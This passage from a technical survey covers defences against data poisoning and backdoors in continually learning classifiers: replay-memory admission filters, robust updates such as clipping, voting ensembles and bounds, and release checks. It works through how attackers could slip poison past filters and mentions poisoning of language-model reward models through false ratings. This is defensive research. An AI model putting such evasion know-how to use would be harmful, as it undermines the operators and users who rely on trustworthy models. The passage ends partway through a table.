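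## What should be allowed into the memory of past examples?

A poisoned image that enters the replay memory can affect the model for months, because the system trains on it again in later updates.

### How the memory fills

Under reservoir sampling, the $n$-th arrival enters a memory of $m$ images with probability $m/n$. After that, the $k$-th arrival displaces any given stored image with probability $1/k$. The chance that an image is in the memory after $N$ arrivals is therefore

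$$\frac{m}{n}\prod_{k=n+1}^{N}\Big(1-\frac{1}{k}\Big)=\frac{m}{n}\cdot\frac{n}{N}=\frac{m}{N}$$

Suppose the shop's memory holds 1,000 images. After the first month's 10,000 labelled images, each has a 10% chance of being in it. At the rates in the ALA test, about 45 poisoned images would enter the memory after entropy selection and about 4 after random selection. If the attacker stopped after the first month, new images would replace the poisoned ones slowly, leaving about 22 of the 45 at the end of the second month and about 4 at the end of the first year. If the attacker carried on, poison would stay at about 4.5% of the memory under entropy selection.

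Each stored image can also count for more than a new one. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Replay through Spatial Coherence in Online Continual Learning*, write the usual training objective with a replay memory as

$$L_t(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell(z_i;\theta)$$

Here $L_t$ is the average loss on the new data, $z_i$ is a stored example with its label, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of replay. With $\lambda=1$, each of the shop's stored images has ten times the weight of a new one, so the 45 stored poisoned images would have as much weight in the second month's update as 450 new ones, even if the attacker sent nothing that month.

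Repetition also makes the model fit stored images unusually closely. In *On the Effectiveness of Lipschitz-Driven Rehearsal in Continual Learning*, Bonicelli, Boschini and colleagues (2022) tried to guess which images from the first task were in a trained model's memory, using only how firmly the model classified slightly altered copies of each image. The guesses were more accurate when the memory was small, because the model had trained on each stored image more often.

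Many systems do not fill the memory purely at random. *LibContinual* (2025) describes how iCaRL uses herding, which picks images whose average features stay close to the class average. *CARES* (2026) divides the memory about equally among the classes, then chooses images that cover the variety within each one. It compares images using a network that never changes, so poison that alters the classifier cannot influence later choices. An attacker who knew that network could still design images that would be chosen.

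Equal shares matter when all the poison belongs to one class, as it does in ALA. With ten equally common classes, the attacker's class would have about 955 clean labelled images and 447 poisoned ones. If the system filled that class's 100 places at random, about 32 would hold poisoned images. If the class were rare, with only 50 clean images that month, about 90 would hold poisoned images.

### How much harm a corrupted memory does

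Bonicelli and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, using a replay method called DER++. As each image entered the memory, they gave it a random label from the current task with probability $p$. They list $p$ as 0.01%, 0.1% and 0.25%, but the true values are probably 1%, 10% and 25%. Their accuracy without poison matches a memory of 500 images, in which even 0.25% would mean only about one wrong label.

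Accuracy fell from 37.1% without poison to 36.1%, 31.4% and 28.7% as the poisoning rate rose. Bonicelli and colleagues also tested their own method, LiDER, which limits how sharply the model's output can change when an input changes slightly. With LiDER, accuracy fell from 39.3% to 38.1%, 35.5% and 30.8%. Most of LiDER's advantage at each rate was already there without poison. It clearly reduced the damage only at the middle rate. At the highest rate, accuracy fell by a little over 8 points with or without LiDER.

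In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026) tested a much more powerful attacker, who could rewrite the memory of a network intrusion detector but had no access to the model. The memory held only 1% of each class's training data, but when the attacker changed every stored label, accuracy fell from over 99% to 0.5%, about the same as for a detector with no memory.

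A backdoor was much harder to notice. The attacker added a timing pattern to some of the stored samples and labelled them harmless. Overall accuracy stayed above 97%, but the detector let through 95–100% of attack traffic that carried the pattern.

A filter at entry doesn't help if an attacker breaks into the memory and alters samples the system has already admitted. The operator could detect such changes by storing a checksum of each sample and its label elsewhere. An outsider who can only submit data has to get it past the admission rule.

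### Self-Purified Replay

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Continual Learning on Noisy Data Streams via Self-Purified Replay*, designed an admission rule for streams in which many labels are wrong. It works as follows:

1. Put incoming samples in a temporary buffer, which held 500 images in the CIFAR-10 tests.
2. When the buffer is full, train a separate network on its images without using the labels. The network learns to give two altered copies of the same image similar features, and different images different features. This is called contrastive learning.
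3. Among the images that share a label, measure the similarity $a_{v,u}$ of each pair, and give each image $v$ a centrality score $c_v$ that satisfies

$$c_v=\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{u} a_{v,u}\,c_u$$

4. Fit two overlapping curves to the scores, one for correct labels and one for wrong ones, to estimate the probability that each label is correct. Do this on five versions of the comparison, each of which randomly drops some of the weaker links, and combine the results.
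5. Admit images to the permanent memory according to that probability. When the memory is full, remove those with the lowest probability.

In the formula, $\lambda$ is a constant that makes the scores consistent with each other. An image scores highly if it resembles other high-scoring images. Suppose four photos are labelled "kettle". Three are kettles with a similarity of 0.8 to each other, and the fourth is a toaster with a similarity of 0.1 to each kettle. The toaster's score is then about a fifth of a kettle's.

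The main model also learns its features without labels, from the images in both buffers. Labels matter only at the end, when the system trains a copy of the model as a classifier on the purified memory. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 when 20%, 40% or 60% of the labels were wrong at random.

| Method | 20% wrong | 40% wrong | 60% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary replay with reservoir sampling | 19.6 | 18.5 | 16.8 |
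| Purified memory alone | 36.5 | 35.7 | 32.5 |
| Label-free training alone | 40.1 | 31.4 | 22.4 |
| Both | 43.9 | 43.0 | 40.0 |

Label-free training contributed more when few labels were wrong, and the purified memory contributed more when many were. The filter removed 75.5% of the wrong labels at the lowest error rate and 54.3% at the highest. On the simpler MNIST digits, it removed at least 93%.

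### Later methods

*May the Forgetting Be with You* (2024) describes two successors. CNLL also moves samples from a temporary buffer to a purified one, but it then trains on the doubtful samples without relying on their labels. PuriDivER chooses samples to balance purity (correct labels) and diversity. The paper also introduces its own method, ABS. *ErrorEraser* (2025) lets errors in, then tries to remove their effect by identifying probably mislabelled samples and adjusting the model's decisions around them.

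Sun and colleagues compared several methods on CIFAR-100 with a memory of 2,000 images. One method in the table, GDumb, trains only on the memory and does not try to purify it. The figures are again accuracy in per cent.

| Method | 20% wrong | 40% wrong | 60% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary replay | 14.3 | 10.2 | 5.1 |
| GDumb | 17.7 | 12.5 | 7.4 |
| ABS | 32.9 | 32.6 | 24.9 |
| PuriDivER | 38.6 | 37.2 | 32.2 |
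| PuriDivER with SPHERE | 39.2 | 39.1 | 36.2 |

All the methods except ordinary replay train further on the memory, which accounts for some of their advantage. But GDumb gained little despite this extra training, so most of the improvement from ABS and PuriDivER probably comes from how they handle wrong labels.

Sun and colleagues' SPHERE method decides how often to replay images already in the memory. Some systems prioritise the stored images whose loss would rise most after the next update, since the model seems to be forgetting them. However, the loss on a wrongly labelled image can also rise, because the model is learning the right answer. SPHERE averages each rise with those of similar images, so an isolated rise counts for less.

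### Does this work against an attacker?

These methods dealt with labels that were wrong because of random errors, confusion between similar classes or careless collection from the web. None of the tests included an attacker trying to get past the filter.

Kim and colleagues' filter requires correctly labelled examples to be the largest group under each label, and random errors rarely prevent this. If 60% of labels are wrong at random among ten equally common classes, 40% of the images labelled "kettle" are still kettles, and each of the other nine classes supplies less than 7%. An attacker can instead put all the poison into one tight group, as Koh and colleagues did to evade other filters.

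For example, suppose four varied kettle photos have a similarity of 0.5 to each other. An attacker adds three nearly identical images with the same label, which have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.2 to the kettle photos. Although the poisoned images are in the minority, their centrality scores are about 1.4 times those of the kettle photos, so the rule would favour them. SPHERE has a similar weakness, because a group of poisoned images whose losses rise together would look like real forgetting. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that systematic corruption can survive their averaging.

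*Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) makes the opposite assumption. It splits each class's images into two groups by their features and usually treats the more compact group as suspicious, because a shared trigger may give images similar features. The system has no replay memory, but the same test could guard one. It would probably catch the three near-copies in the example, but it might also reject a supplier's clean photos of one kettle against a white background. An operator therefore has to know which kind of error to expect before choosing between the two rules.

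Clean-label backdoors would get past any filter that looks for wrong labels. Training without labels does not help if the attacker has altered the image itself, and in Self-Purified Replay the main model learns features even from images that the filter keeps out of the permanent memory.

Alfous and Kuniyilh (2026) argue in *Backdoor Attacks on Contrastive Continual Learning for IoT Systems* that contrastive learning could make such backdoors last longer. If images with a trigger end up close to the attacker's chosen class, each replay pulls them together again, and methods that preserve features between tasks preserve this connection too. They rate replay's effect on backdoors as stronger in contrastive than in ordinary continual learning. However, they report no experiments, so the rating is a hypothesis about the mechanism, and their proposed defences, such as regular audits of the memory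 and deliberate partial forgetting, are untested in the paper.

### When a memory protects the model

Forgetting sometimes helps the defender. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (2024) found that existing backdoors faded as models learned from new data, except those from two attacks designed to last. If the memory contains triggered images, replaying them could reteach the model an ordinary backdoor that would otherwise fade. But clean stored images can limit the damage from a poisoned update.

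Hu and Duan say this is why iCaRL withstood the attack better than EWC, which keeps no examples, when the attacker shifted 10 of 100 tasks. In the CIFAR-100 version of that test, each task had 500 images, and the memory held five images from each of the 100 classes. Once the memory was full, the model therefore trained on equal numbers of new and stored images.

If 10% of the tasks and 10% of the stored images were poisoned, 55% of the training images would be poisoned during an attack, compared with 100% without the memory. During each of the other 90 updates, 5% would be poisoned instead of none. The average over all 100 updates is 10% either way, but the memory spreads the poison out, so clean images always make up a large part of the training data.

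In the test where iCaRL did worse, the attacker could poison every task. The memory then fills with poisoned images, leaving no clean ones to dilute the attack. Hu and Duan also point out that their version of iCaRL does not penalize changes to the weights, so the attacker's noise could push the model further in its most sensitive directions.

The two tests do not isolate the effect of frequency, because the occasional attack was a constant shift and the frequent one was noise. Hu and Duan also did not combine replay with EWC's penalty, and the combination might protect against both attacks.

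### What strict admission costs

A stricter rule keeps out more poison but can leave only typical examples in the memory. On WebVision, a collection of photographs with labels from the web, label-free training alone reached 48.0% accuracy, and adding Kim and colleagues' filter reduced this to 40.0%. They suggest that some classes, such as "Spiral" and "Cinema", are too varied to form one clear group. They also propose making the memory more diverse in future work, a goal PuriDivER later pursued.

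The shop would have this problem with a new style of toaster. If the new style made up 5% of toaster images, a random choice of 100 would include about five images of it. A centrality filter might admit none, because they resemble few of the other toaster images. Unlike an intake filter, it would still let the model learn the new style in this month's update, but the model could forget it over the following months. Accuracy measured straight after the update would not reveal the loss, so the operator would have to test the model on the new style again later.

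Rare classes are even harder to filter. In the data that Ariffin and colleagues used, one type of attack had only seven training examples among more than 680,000. No filter can reliably find the main group among seven samples, and rejecting even two would remove more than a quarter of the detector's examples of that attack. Lin, Ye and colleagues leave classes with fewer than ten examples unfiltered for this reason. This preserves the rare examples but also lets an attacker add a few poisoned samples to those classes unchecked.

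A person could inspect these small classes by hand. Even checking the shop's whole memory of 1,000 images at ten seconds each would take less than three hours. That would catch wrong labels and visible tampering, but not a pattern too faint to see.

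## Can the update itself be made to tolerate poison?

A robust update limits how far any one sample, batch or month of data can move the model, so poison that gets past the earlier checks does less harm. For some robust updates, researchers have proved a limit on the damage that any attack of a certain kind can do. For others, researchers have shown only that they withstood particular attacks, and a different attack might defeat them.

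### Limiting the influence of each sample

Ordinary training averages the gradients of all the samples in a batch and takes a step based on the average. Three common changes to this step are:

- **Trimmed loss.** The system drops a fixed share of the batch, choosing the samples with the highest losses, and trains on the rest. This assumes that the model fits poisoned samples badly and that the operator can roughly guess how many there are.
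- **Gradient clipping.** The system shortens any gradient longer than a cap $C$ to length $C$. This assumes that poison works through a few large gradients.
- **Added noise.** The system adds random numbers to the average gradient to mask the effect of a few samples. It usually clips the gradients as well, because noise can only mask an effect of limited size.

With clipping, the update for a batch of $n$ samples with gradients $g_i$ becomes

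$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\,\min\Big(1,\frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\Big)$$

For example, suppose a model with one weight trains on a batch of ten samples at a learning rate of 0.1. Nine clean samples each have a gradient of $-1$, and one poisoned sample has a gradient of $+20$.

| Update | Average gradient | Change in the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Clean samples only | −1.0 | +0.10 |
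| All ten samples, no clipping | +1.1 | −0.11 |
| All ten samples, each clipped at 2 | −0.7 | +0.07 |

One bad sample reverses the update unless the system clips gradients, in which case the weight moves in the right direction, though not as far. Clipping the average gradient at 2 would not have helped, because the average is only 1.1. The system has to clip each sample's gradient separately, which usually takes more computation and memory.

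With clipping, an attacker who replaces $k$ samples in the batch can change the weights after a single step by at most $2\eta kC/n$. But the next step starts from the altered weights, so the differences can build up. The guarantee is also weak when poison fills much of the batch, as it did in the first round of the ALA test.

Poison can also have gradients of ordinary size, as clean-label images often do. Even so, clipping prevented much of the damage in the accumulative attack that Zhu and colleagues tested.

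Noise can support a broader, statistical guarantee. If the noise is large compared with the effect of the poisoned samples, training would have been almost as likely to produce the same model without them. Differential privacy uses this idea to protect individuals' data, and *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) notes that it can give guarantees in some limited poisoning settings.

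However, the noise also masks the signal from the clean samples. In the example, one replaced sample can change the average clipped gradient by up to 0.4. Noise with a standard deviation of 2 is five times that, but it would send a fully clean update in the wrong direction about 31% of the time. Larger batches reduce the noise needed to mask one sample, but not the noise needed to mask a fixed share of the batch, because that share's effect on the average stays the same.

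### Rejecting samples that the model finds implausible

In *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings*, Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González (2019) tested a rule similar to trimming. The system skips a sample if the current model gives its label a probability below a threshold $\beta$. They set $\beta$ to 0.1, which with cross-entropy loss means skipping every sample whose loss is above 2.3. Unlike trimming, which always drops the same share of a batch, this rule can drop anything from none to all of it.

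The test used handwritten digits and a logistic regression model that learned from batches of 32. The attacker supplied 10% of the data and wanted the model to confuse 6s with 9s. To do this, the attacker adjusted each poisoned digit's pixels to maximise the model's error after its next update. Without the rule, the error rate between the two digits rose from 12% to 25%. With the rule, the attack had no visible effect, and the rule did not reduce accuracy before the attack began. Collinge and colleagues expect attackers to respond with subtler and more persistent poison, so this result is not a guarantee.

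The rule can also prevent the model from adapting to real drift. Suppose the shop moves trainers from "sportswear" to "footwear", and the model gives "footwear" a probability of 3% for a typical trainer. The system skips the first relabelled image, which leaves the weights unchanged, so it skips the next one too, and the model may never learn the new category however many correct examples arrive. Collinge and colleagues acknowledge that a high threshold makes the system less able to adapt, while a low one admits more poison.

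### Combining a fast learner with a slow one

Collinge and colleagues also tried running two classifiers with different learning rates. The fast one follows drift quickly, and the slow one barely reacts to a short attack. The system combines their predictions as

$$f(x)=\lambda\,f_{\text{fast}}(x)+(1-\lambda)\,f_{\text{slow}}(x)$$

It adjusts $\lambda$ by gradient descent to reduce the combined model's loss on a validation set. In the test, the learning rates were 0.1 and 0.0001, and $\lambda$ could vary between 0.08 and 0.92.

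Suppose every reading given to the one-weight estimator from earlier suddenly rises by the same amount. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimator absorbs 88% of the change after 20 updates. With a rate of 0.0001, it absorbs 0.2%. But if the change is real, the slower estimator needs almost 7,000 updates to get halfway to the new value, while the faster one needs about seven.

Collinge and colleagues trained both classifiers on 10,000 digits and then attacked them with a stream that was 17% poison. Before the attack, $\lambda$ was 0.92, so the fast classifier dominated. During the attack, $\lambda$ gradually fell to 0.08, which reduced the damage, and returned to 0.92 once the fast classifier recovered. An operator therefore doesn't have to accept the slow learner's poor adaptation all the time.

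The switch worked because the validation set contained 200 clean samples that the attacker could not alter. Collinge and colleagues suggest using recent training samples instead, but an attacker could poison those and make the fast classifier look better. If the clean set is old, the slow classifier would do better on it after real drift, and the system would switch to the slow classifier just when it needed the fast one. The operator therefore needs a small trusted set that is also up to date. Even then, a long attack would eventually move the slow classifier too.

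### Splitting the data among many models

Voting can give a guarantee that doesn't depend on what the poison looks like. A partition ensemble divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and predicts the class with the most votes. A fixed rule, such as a calculation on the image file, assigns each image to one part, so adding an image affects only one model and changes at most one vote. The proof also requires training to be deterministic, so that the same data always produce the same model.

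If the leading class has $v_1$ votes and the runner-up has $v_2$, an attacker who adds $m$ images cannot change the prediction as long as

$$v_1-m>v_2+m$$

Suppose 30 of 50 models vote "kettle", 14 vote "toaster" and the rest vote for other classes. At worst, seven poisoned images change the vote to 23 against 21, which leaves the prediction the same, but an eighth could produce a tie.

As the number of poisoned images grows, the guarantee requires more models, each trained on fewer images. If 50 of the shop's 10,000 labelled images were poisoned, the leading class would need a margin of more than 100 votes. Even if all the models agreed, the shop would need at least 101 of them, each trained on about 99 images. Entropy selection under ALA could bring in 447 poisoned images, and the shop would then need 895 models with about 11 images each, or roughly one per class. *Temporal Robustness against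 Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) notes that defences based on the number of poisoned samples may tolerate only 0.1% of the dataset or less, which for the shop would be ten images or fewer.

Splitting the data also makes it harder to learn new products. If 50 labelled photos show a new product, at most 50 of the 101 models are trained on any of them.

### Giving each month a vote

Wang and Feizi limit the time an attacker has, not the number of samples. An attacker who can add 500 images can often add 5,000, for example by opening more accounts, but cannot go back and add them to last year's data. The method uses two measures of an attack, counted here in months:

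$$\text{earliness}=t_{\text{now}}-t_{\text{first}}+1\qquad\text{duration}=t_{\text{last}}-t_{\text{first}}+1$$

Here $t_{\text{first}}$ and $t_{\text{last}}$ are the dates of the first and last poisoned samples, and $t_{\text{now}}$ is when data collection ends. An attack that runs from March to May has a duration of three months, and if collection ends in August, its earliness is six months. The attacker can add or remove any number of samples during the attack but cannot backdate them.

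The defence, temporal aggregation, trains one new model each month on the latest $n$ months of data. The latest $k$ models then vote. Suppose $n=1$, $k=24$, and the attack began no more than $\tau$ months ago. It can have affected only the latest $\tau$ models. Let $v_1$ be the votes for the leading class among the older models, and $v_2$ the most votes for any other class among them. The prediction is safe if

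$$v_1>v_2+\tau$$

If an attack began eight months ago, 16 of the 24 models predate it. If those 16 vote 13 to 3, the prediction is safe, because it would still win 13 to 11 if the other eight all voted against it. If they vote 12 to 4, the attacker could force a tie. Once the attack has lasted 12 months, no prediction is certain to be safe.

The guarantee for duration is harder to meet because the attack could have happened at any time in the past 24 months. For every possible timing, the unaffected models from before and after the attack must together have a large enough lead. Training each model on $n > 1$ months of data makes this harder still, since an attack lasting $\tau$ months can then affect $\tau+n-1$ models. With $n=3$, a six-month attack can affect eight models.

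Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 headlines that HuffPost published between February 2012 and December 2017. The task was to predict which of 41 categories each headline belonged to. They used an existing language model to turn headlines into lists of numbers and trained only a simple classifier on those. For each of the last 35 months, they tested models trained on earlier months.

The most accurate single model was trained on only the latest month of data and reached 54.09% accuracy. Voting among 24 monthly models was only slightly less accurate, and a sizeable share of the predictions were guaranteed against attacks that had begun up to 8–11 months earlier, or had lasted up to 6–9 months. Adding more models greatly increased this protection and slightly reduced accuracy. The protection figures come from counting the predictions that the theorem covers, not from testing attacks.

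Training takes little extra compute because the operator trains only one model a month and keeps the old ones. Making a prediction requires all $k$ models, but they can share most of the computation if they use the same feature extractor.

The guarantee holds only if each month's clean data would be the same with or without an attack. Active learning can break this condition. A model poisoned in March might determine which clean images annotators label in April, so the attack would affect April's model even if the attacker had stopped. Starting each model from the previous month's weights, or replaying poisoned images from memory, would also carry the attack forward. To keep the guarantee, the shop would have to train each model separately and choose images without using a model that the attacker could have influenced.

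### Bounds on an attacker who watches and reacts

Bose and colleagues studied an attack that continues for as long as the model learns. At each step, the attacker supplies the next sample with a fixed probability $\epsilon$, and otherwise the learner receives a clean one. The attacker sees the model's weights throughout and can use them to choose each poisoned sample. The sample only has to come from a permitted set, such as the inputs that a norm filter accepts.

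They proved a limit on the average damage over a long stream. Let $\ell_{\text{adv}}(\theta)$ be the damage when the model has weights $\theta$, and let $\theta'$ be the weights after the next update. For any function $\lambda$ that gives each set of weights a score,

$$\text{average damage}\;\le\;\sup_{\theta,\,z}\Big[\ell_{\text{adv}}(\theta)+\mathbb{E}\,\lambda(\theta')-\lambda(\theta)\Big]$$

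where $z$ is the attacker's sample and "sup" means the largest possible value. Suppose the damage at one step plus the expected rise in the score is never more than $B$. Over many steps, the rises and falls in the score nearly cancel, so the average damage cannot exceed $B$ either. The defender can use any score, but a badly chosen one gives a limit too high to be useful.

For example, suppose an estimator has a learning rate of 0.1 and the clean readings average 10. The attacker supplies 5% of the readings, none above 14, and wants to push the estimate up. The damage is $\theta-10$, and a convenient score is $\lambda(\theta)=\theta/0.1$. One update then raises the expected score by the average reading minus $\theta$. Adding the damage cancels $\theta$ and leaves the average reading minus 10, which is at most

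$$0.95\times10+0.05\times14-10=0.2$$

The average error therefore cannot exceed 0.2, however the attacker reacts. The attacker can approach 0.2 by sending 14 every time, so watching the model gives no advantage in this case. A stricter limit on the permitted readings reduces the long-run bias, whereas a lower learning rate only delays it.

For larger problems, the defender has to search by computer for a good score. Bose and colleagues did this for estimating averages and for two-class linear classifiers, and outlined an extension to more classes. They also applied it to a simple reward model, which predicts how people would rate a language model's answers. Attackers may be able to influence such a model by giving false ratings.

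For the classifiers, the defence adds a penalty of $\tfrac{\sigma}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss, which keeps the length of the weight vector at or below $1/\sigma$. Bose and colleagues tried values of $\sigma$ from 0.003 to 0.06, which correspond to maximum lengths of about 333 and 17. They chose $\sigma$ and the learning rate on related problems, where they scored each choice by the loss on clean data plus a multiple of the bound. For instance, they tuned both on pairs of digits such as 4 and 9, then used them to distinguish 1 from 7.

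They computed bounds for poisoning rates between 1% and 5% on digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 images. They also attacked the classifiers by flipping labels and adjusting poisoned samples to increase the loss. The measured loss was always below the bound. On the reward models, badly chosen settings had higher bounds and greater losses under attack, which suggests that the bound is useful for choosing settings.

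The penalty also makes learning from clean data worse, because it pulls the weights towards zero. With a penalty of $\sigma=0.25$, the simple estimator settles at the average reading divided by 1.25. If the true value is 10, it settles at 8 without an attack. An attacker who raises the average reading by 1 moves the penalised estimate from 8 to 8.8, and an ordinary estimate from 10 to 11. The penalty reduces the attacker's effect by 0.2 but adds an error of 2 even without an attack. In classification the harm may be much smaller, since shrinking all the weights equally does not change which class a linear model predicts.

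The evidence for adding noise is weaker. In a test with 20-dimensional data, Bose and colleagues found that carefully shaped noise reduced the error under attack. But in their bound for that problem, noise only adds a non-negative term, so it cannot lower the bound. Their calculation also understates the harm noise does on clean data, because it counts only the noise from the latest update. With a learning rate of 0.1, noise left over from earlier updates makes the long-run variance about five times as large.

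All the bounds assume that the distribution of clean data stays the same. They limit long-run damage, but they don't show how well the learner would follow real drift. Bose and colleagues leave efficient bounds for neural networks to future work.

### Regularisation tuned to an attack

Hu and Duan propose a robust feature defence for the regularised update, in which the matrix $H_t$ determines how strongly to penalise a change in each direction. They assume that the attacker may poison every task but adds only noise that averages to zero, with variance up to a known limit $M$. The attacker does the most damage by concentrating this noise in the directions where it moves the model furthest, so the defender increases the penalty there.

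Before each update, the system estimates how far the current weights may be from the right values. It then finds the penalty that minimises the expected error under the worst noise allowed. After training, it revises this estimate as if that worst case had happened, so it doesn't need to know which tasks were poisoned.

With one weight and one reading per task, let $R$ be the expected squared error of the current estimate and $\sigma^2$ the variance of ordinary noise. The best update moves the estimate this fraction of the way towards the new reading:

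$$\frac{R}{R+\sigma^2}\ \text{ if there is no attack},\qquad \frac{R}{R+\sigma^2+M}\ \text{ if there may be one}$$

If $R=1$, $\sigma^2=1$ and $M=8$, the ordinary update moves halfway to the reading and the robust update moves a tenth of the way. The table gives the expected squared error after one update.

| Update | Attacked | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| Robust | 0.90 | 0.82 |

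The robust update prevents the error from more than doubling under attack, but it learns much less from a clean reading. After nine clean readings, the ordinary estimator has closed 90% of the initial gap on average, and the robust one 50%. Both then take ever smaller steps, which works only if the right answer never changes.

Hu and Duan's proof applies to linear regression in which every task has the same true weights and the attacker alters only the labels. It also covers only a special case in which the directions that need extra protection stay the same. Let $\gamma_j$ measure how much information each task contains about direction $j$. With the standard penalty, their upper bound on the attack's contribution to the error after $T$ tasks is roughly

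$$\max_j \frac{M}{T\gamma_j}$$

One direction with little information can dominate this bound. If $\gamma_j$ is 100 for one feature and 1 for another, the second makes the bound 100 times as large as the first would alone. The robust defence replaces this maximum with a term that combines the protected directions, so one weak direction matters less. For a fixed $M$, both bounds shrink in proportion to $1/T$, so the robust defence reduces the bound at a given time but does not make it shrink at a faster rate. Because both are upper bounds, the smaller one does not by itself prove that the actual error is smaller.

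In Hu and Duan's experiments, the defence reduced error faster on artificial data. On CIFAR-100, they trained a linear classifier on features from an existing network, and the defence lost less accuracy than EWC and iCaRL under an attack on all tasks. But if the attacker can consistently push the data in one direction, the limit theorem described earlier applies, and no choice of $H_t$ can guarantee convergence in every case.

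*PROACT* combines regularisation with other ways of protecting old knowledge. *Defending Continual Learners against BrainWash* (2025), a master's thesis from the University of Pisa, proposes it as a defence against *BrainWash*, the attack that uses reconstructed examples to make a model forget old tasks. PROACT uses a similar reconstruction for defence, in three parts:

1. It uses the model to create approximate examples of past tasks, so the operator doesn't need to have stored any.
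2. It restricts the direction of each gradient step, a method called gradient projection. The usual version removes the part of the step that would interfere with old tasks.
3. It penalises changes in the model's internal features as well as in its weights.

Suppose old tasks depend only on the first of two weights, and the gradient on the new data is $(3,4)$. Projection changes it to $(0,4)$, so the update does not change the first weight, whether the data are poisoned or clean. This suits a system that learns new classes while the old ones stay the same. But if the shop changes the correct label for trainers, the model may need to make the change that projection blocks.

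The thesis reports that PROACT substantially reduced forgetting with several regularised methods, even under the hardest attacks tested. These results cover one attack and do not guarantee protection. The thesis also found that BrainWash leaves statistical traces in the poisoned samples. A filter might detect these traces, but it would need a large trusted set, which is the thesis's reason for seeking a defence inside the update.

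### What happens to samples that are rare but genuine?

All these methods restrict genuine data as well as poison. In the clipping example, suppose the sample with a gradient of $+20$ is a correctly labelled photo of a new product. Clipping it to 2 removes 90% of its influence, so the model would need about ten such photos to match the effect of one unclipped photo. A higher cap would help the model learn but would give an attacker's sample the same extra influence.

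In the voting methods, the proof of robustness also limits how fast the system can learn. If no attack lasting eight months can change a prediction, then eight months of correct new data cannot change it either. Suppose 24 monthly models vote and the older ones all classify a new product as a toaster. Even if each new model classifies it correctly from the start, the shop has to wait 13 months for a majority. With six models, it would wait only four months, but an attacker could also change the prediction in four. The wait is shorter if the older models disagree, and six new models out of 24 are enough if the rest split as evenly as possible among four wrong classes.

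Wang and Feizi's results on headlines give some evidence of what happens when older data dilute newer data. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of a single model trained on the latest month alone or on a longer period.

| Category | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 54.09 | 53.77 | 53.47 | 53.15 |
| World news | 59.00 | 46.59 | 36.79 | 25.56 |
| Politics | 62.13 | 57.52 | 55.36 | 53.96 |
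| Travel | 52.30 | 56.65 | 59.46 | 62.26 |
| College | 42.30 | 49.30 | 51.68 | 57.28 |

Overall accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, but accuracy on world news fell by more than 33 points. Wang and Feizi attribute such falls to changes in the news over time. Travel and college headlines changed less, so the extra examples helped. These figures come from models trained on pooled data rather than from the vote, but a vote among 24 monthly models also gives the latest month little influence. An operator who checked only overall accuracy could conclude that a robust update does almost no harm.

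The shop could help the model learn from genuine photos of new products by having a person review the images that clipping restricts most, then training on the approved ones without clipping. If clipping had a large effect on 1% of the 10,000 labelled images, checking those 100 at ten seconds each would take about 17 minutes. However, a clean-label image with a faint trigger could pass the review and regain its full influence.

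## Can a poisoned update be caught before release and undone?

If a new version fails the release check, the operator restores the copy saved before the update. That copy has to include everything the update changes. If the shop restored the weights but left the month's images in the replay memory, the next update would train on the same poisoned images.

A release check can examine how the whole batch changed the model, which no earlier defence can do. Poisoned images that look normal one at a time may still have a visible effect together.

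### Testing accuracy

The obvious test is to measure the model's accuracy on images it did not train on. This reveals little if those images come from the same batch as the training images, because they share the same flaws, as in the example of the blurred kettles and sharp toasters.

A trusted set of older images is more useful. Pawlak and colleagues measured accuracy on clean images of the earlier Tiny ImageNet classes straight after the poisoned update. It was 39.8% without an attack, 32.5% when the attacker had blurred half of the new classes, and 21.2% when the attacker had blurred all of them. An operator with such a set could see these drops, but would need to know how much forgetting a clean update causes. To check whether the model has learned the new classes properly, the operator would need trusted images of those too.

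Overall accuracy can also hide damage to a single class. Suppose the shop tests each version on 1,000 trusted images, ten of which show kettles. If an update makes the model misclassify half of all kettles, the shop sees five extra errors. Any update corrects a few answers and breaks a few others, so five extra errors would not stand out. Testing each class separately would help, but only with many more trusted images of each class.

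Even a large trusted set is unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because none of its images contains the trigger. The operator could instead search the model for a trigger. Neural Cleanse, for example, assumes that the trigger is a small pattern and tries to reconstruct it from the model. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) found in *Poison Forensics* that Neural Cleanse worked on patterns added digitally, such as a yellow square, but found nothing when the trigger was a pair of glasses that people wore in photographs or a set of altered features in malware files.

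### Measuring how much the model has changed inside

Pawlak and colleagues' detector does not use accuracy. It measures how much an update changes the activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next:

1. Choose an early task that is believed to be clean, and train the model on it.
2. Run that task's data through the versions from before and after training. For each layer, average the activations over the data and measure the distance between the two averages.
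3. Add up the distances layer by layer, and plot the running total. Measure the angle between the horizontal and a line from the first point to the last.
4. Repeat this with several random seeds, and use the largest angle as the threshold $\alpha$.
5. After each later update, measure the angle $\beta$ in the same way. If $\beta > \alpha$, restore the saved weights and skip the task.

If $v_l$ is the distance at layer $l$ and the $L$ layers are one unit apart on the plot, then

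$$\tan\beta=\frac{v_2+v_3+\cdots+v_L}{L-1}$$

The angle therefore measures the average change per layer, excluding the first layer. For example, an update with distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 has running totals of 1, 3, 6 and 10 and an angle of about 72°. An update with distances of 1, 3, 5 and 7 has an angle of about 79°, so the detector would flag it if the first update had set the threshold.

Pawlak and colleagues tested the detector on ten-class tasks from CIFAR-100. They also tried lower thresholds, based on percentiles of the clean angles. In the table, accuracy is the percentage of all tasks, clean and poisoned, that the detector classified correctly.

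| Threshold | BASE attacks caught (%) | BASE accuracy (%) | BAIT attacks caught (%) | BAIT accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
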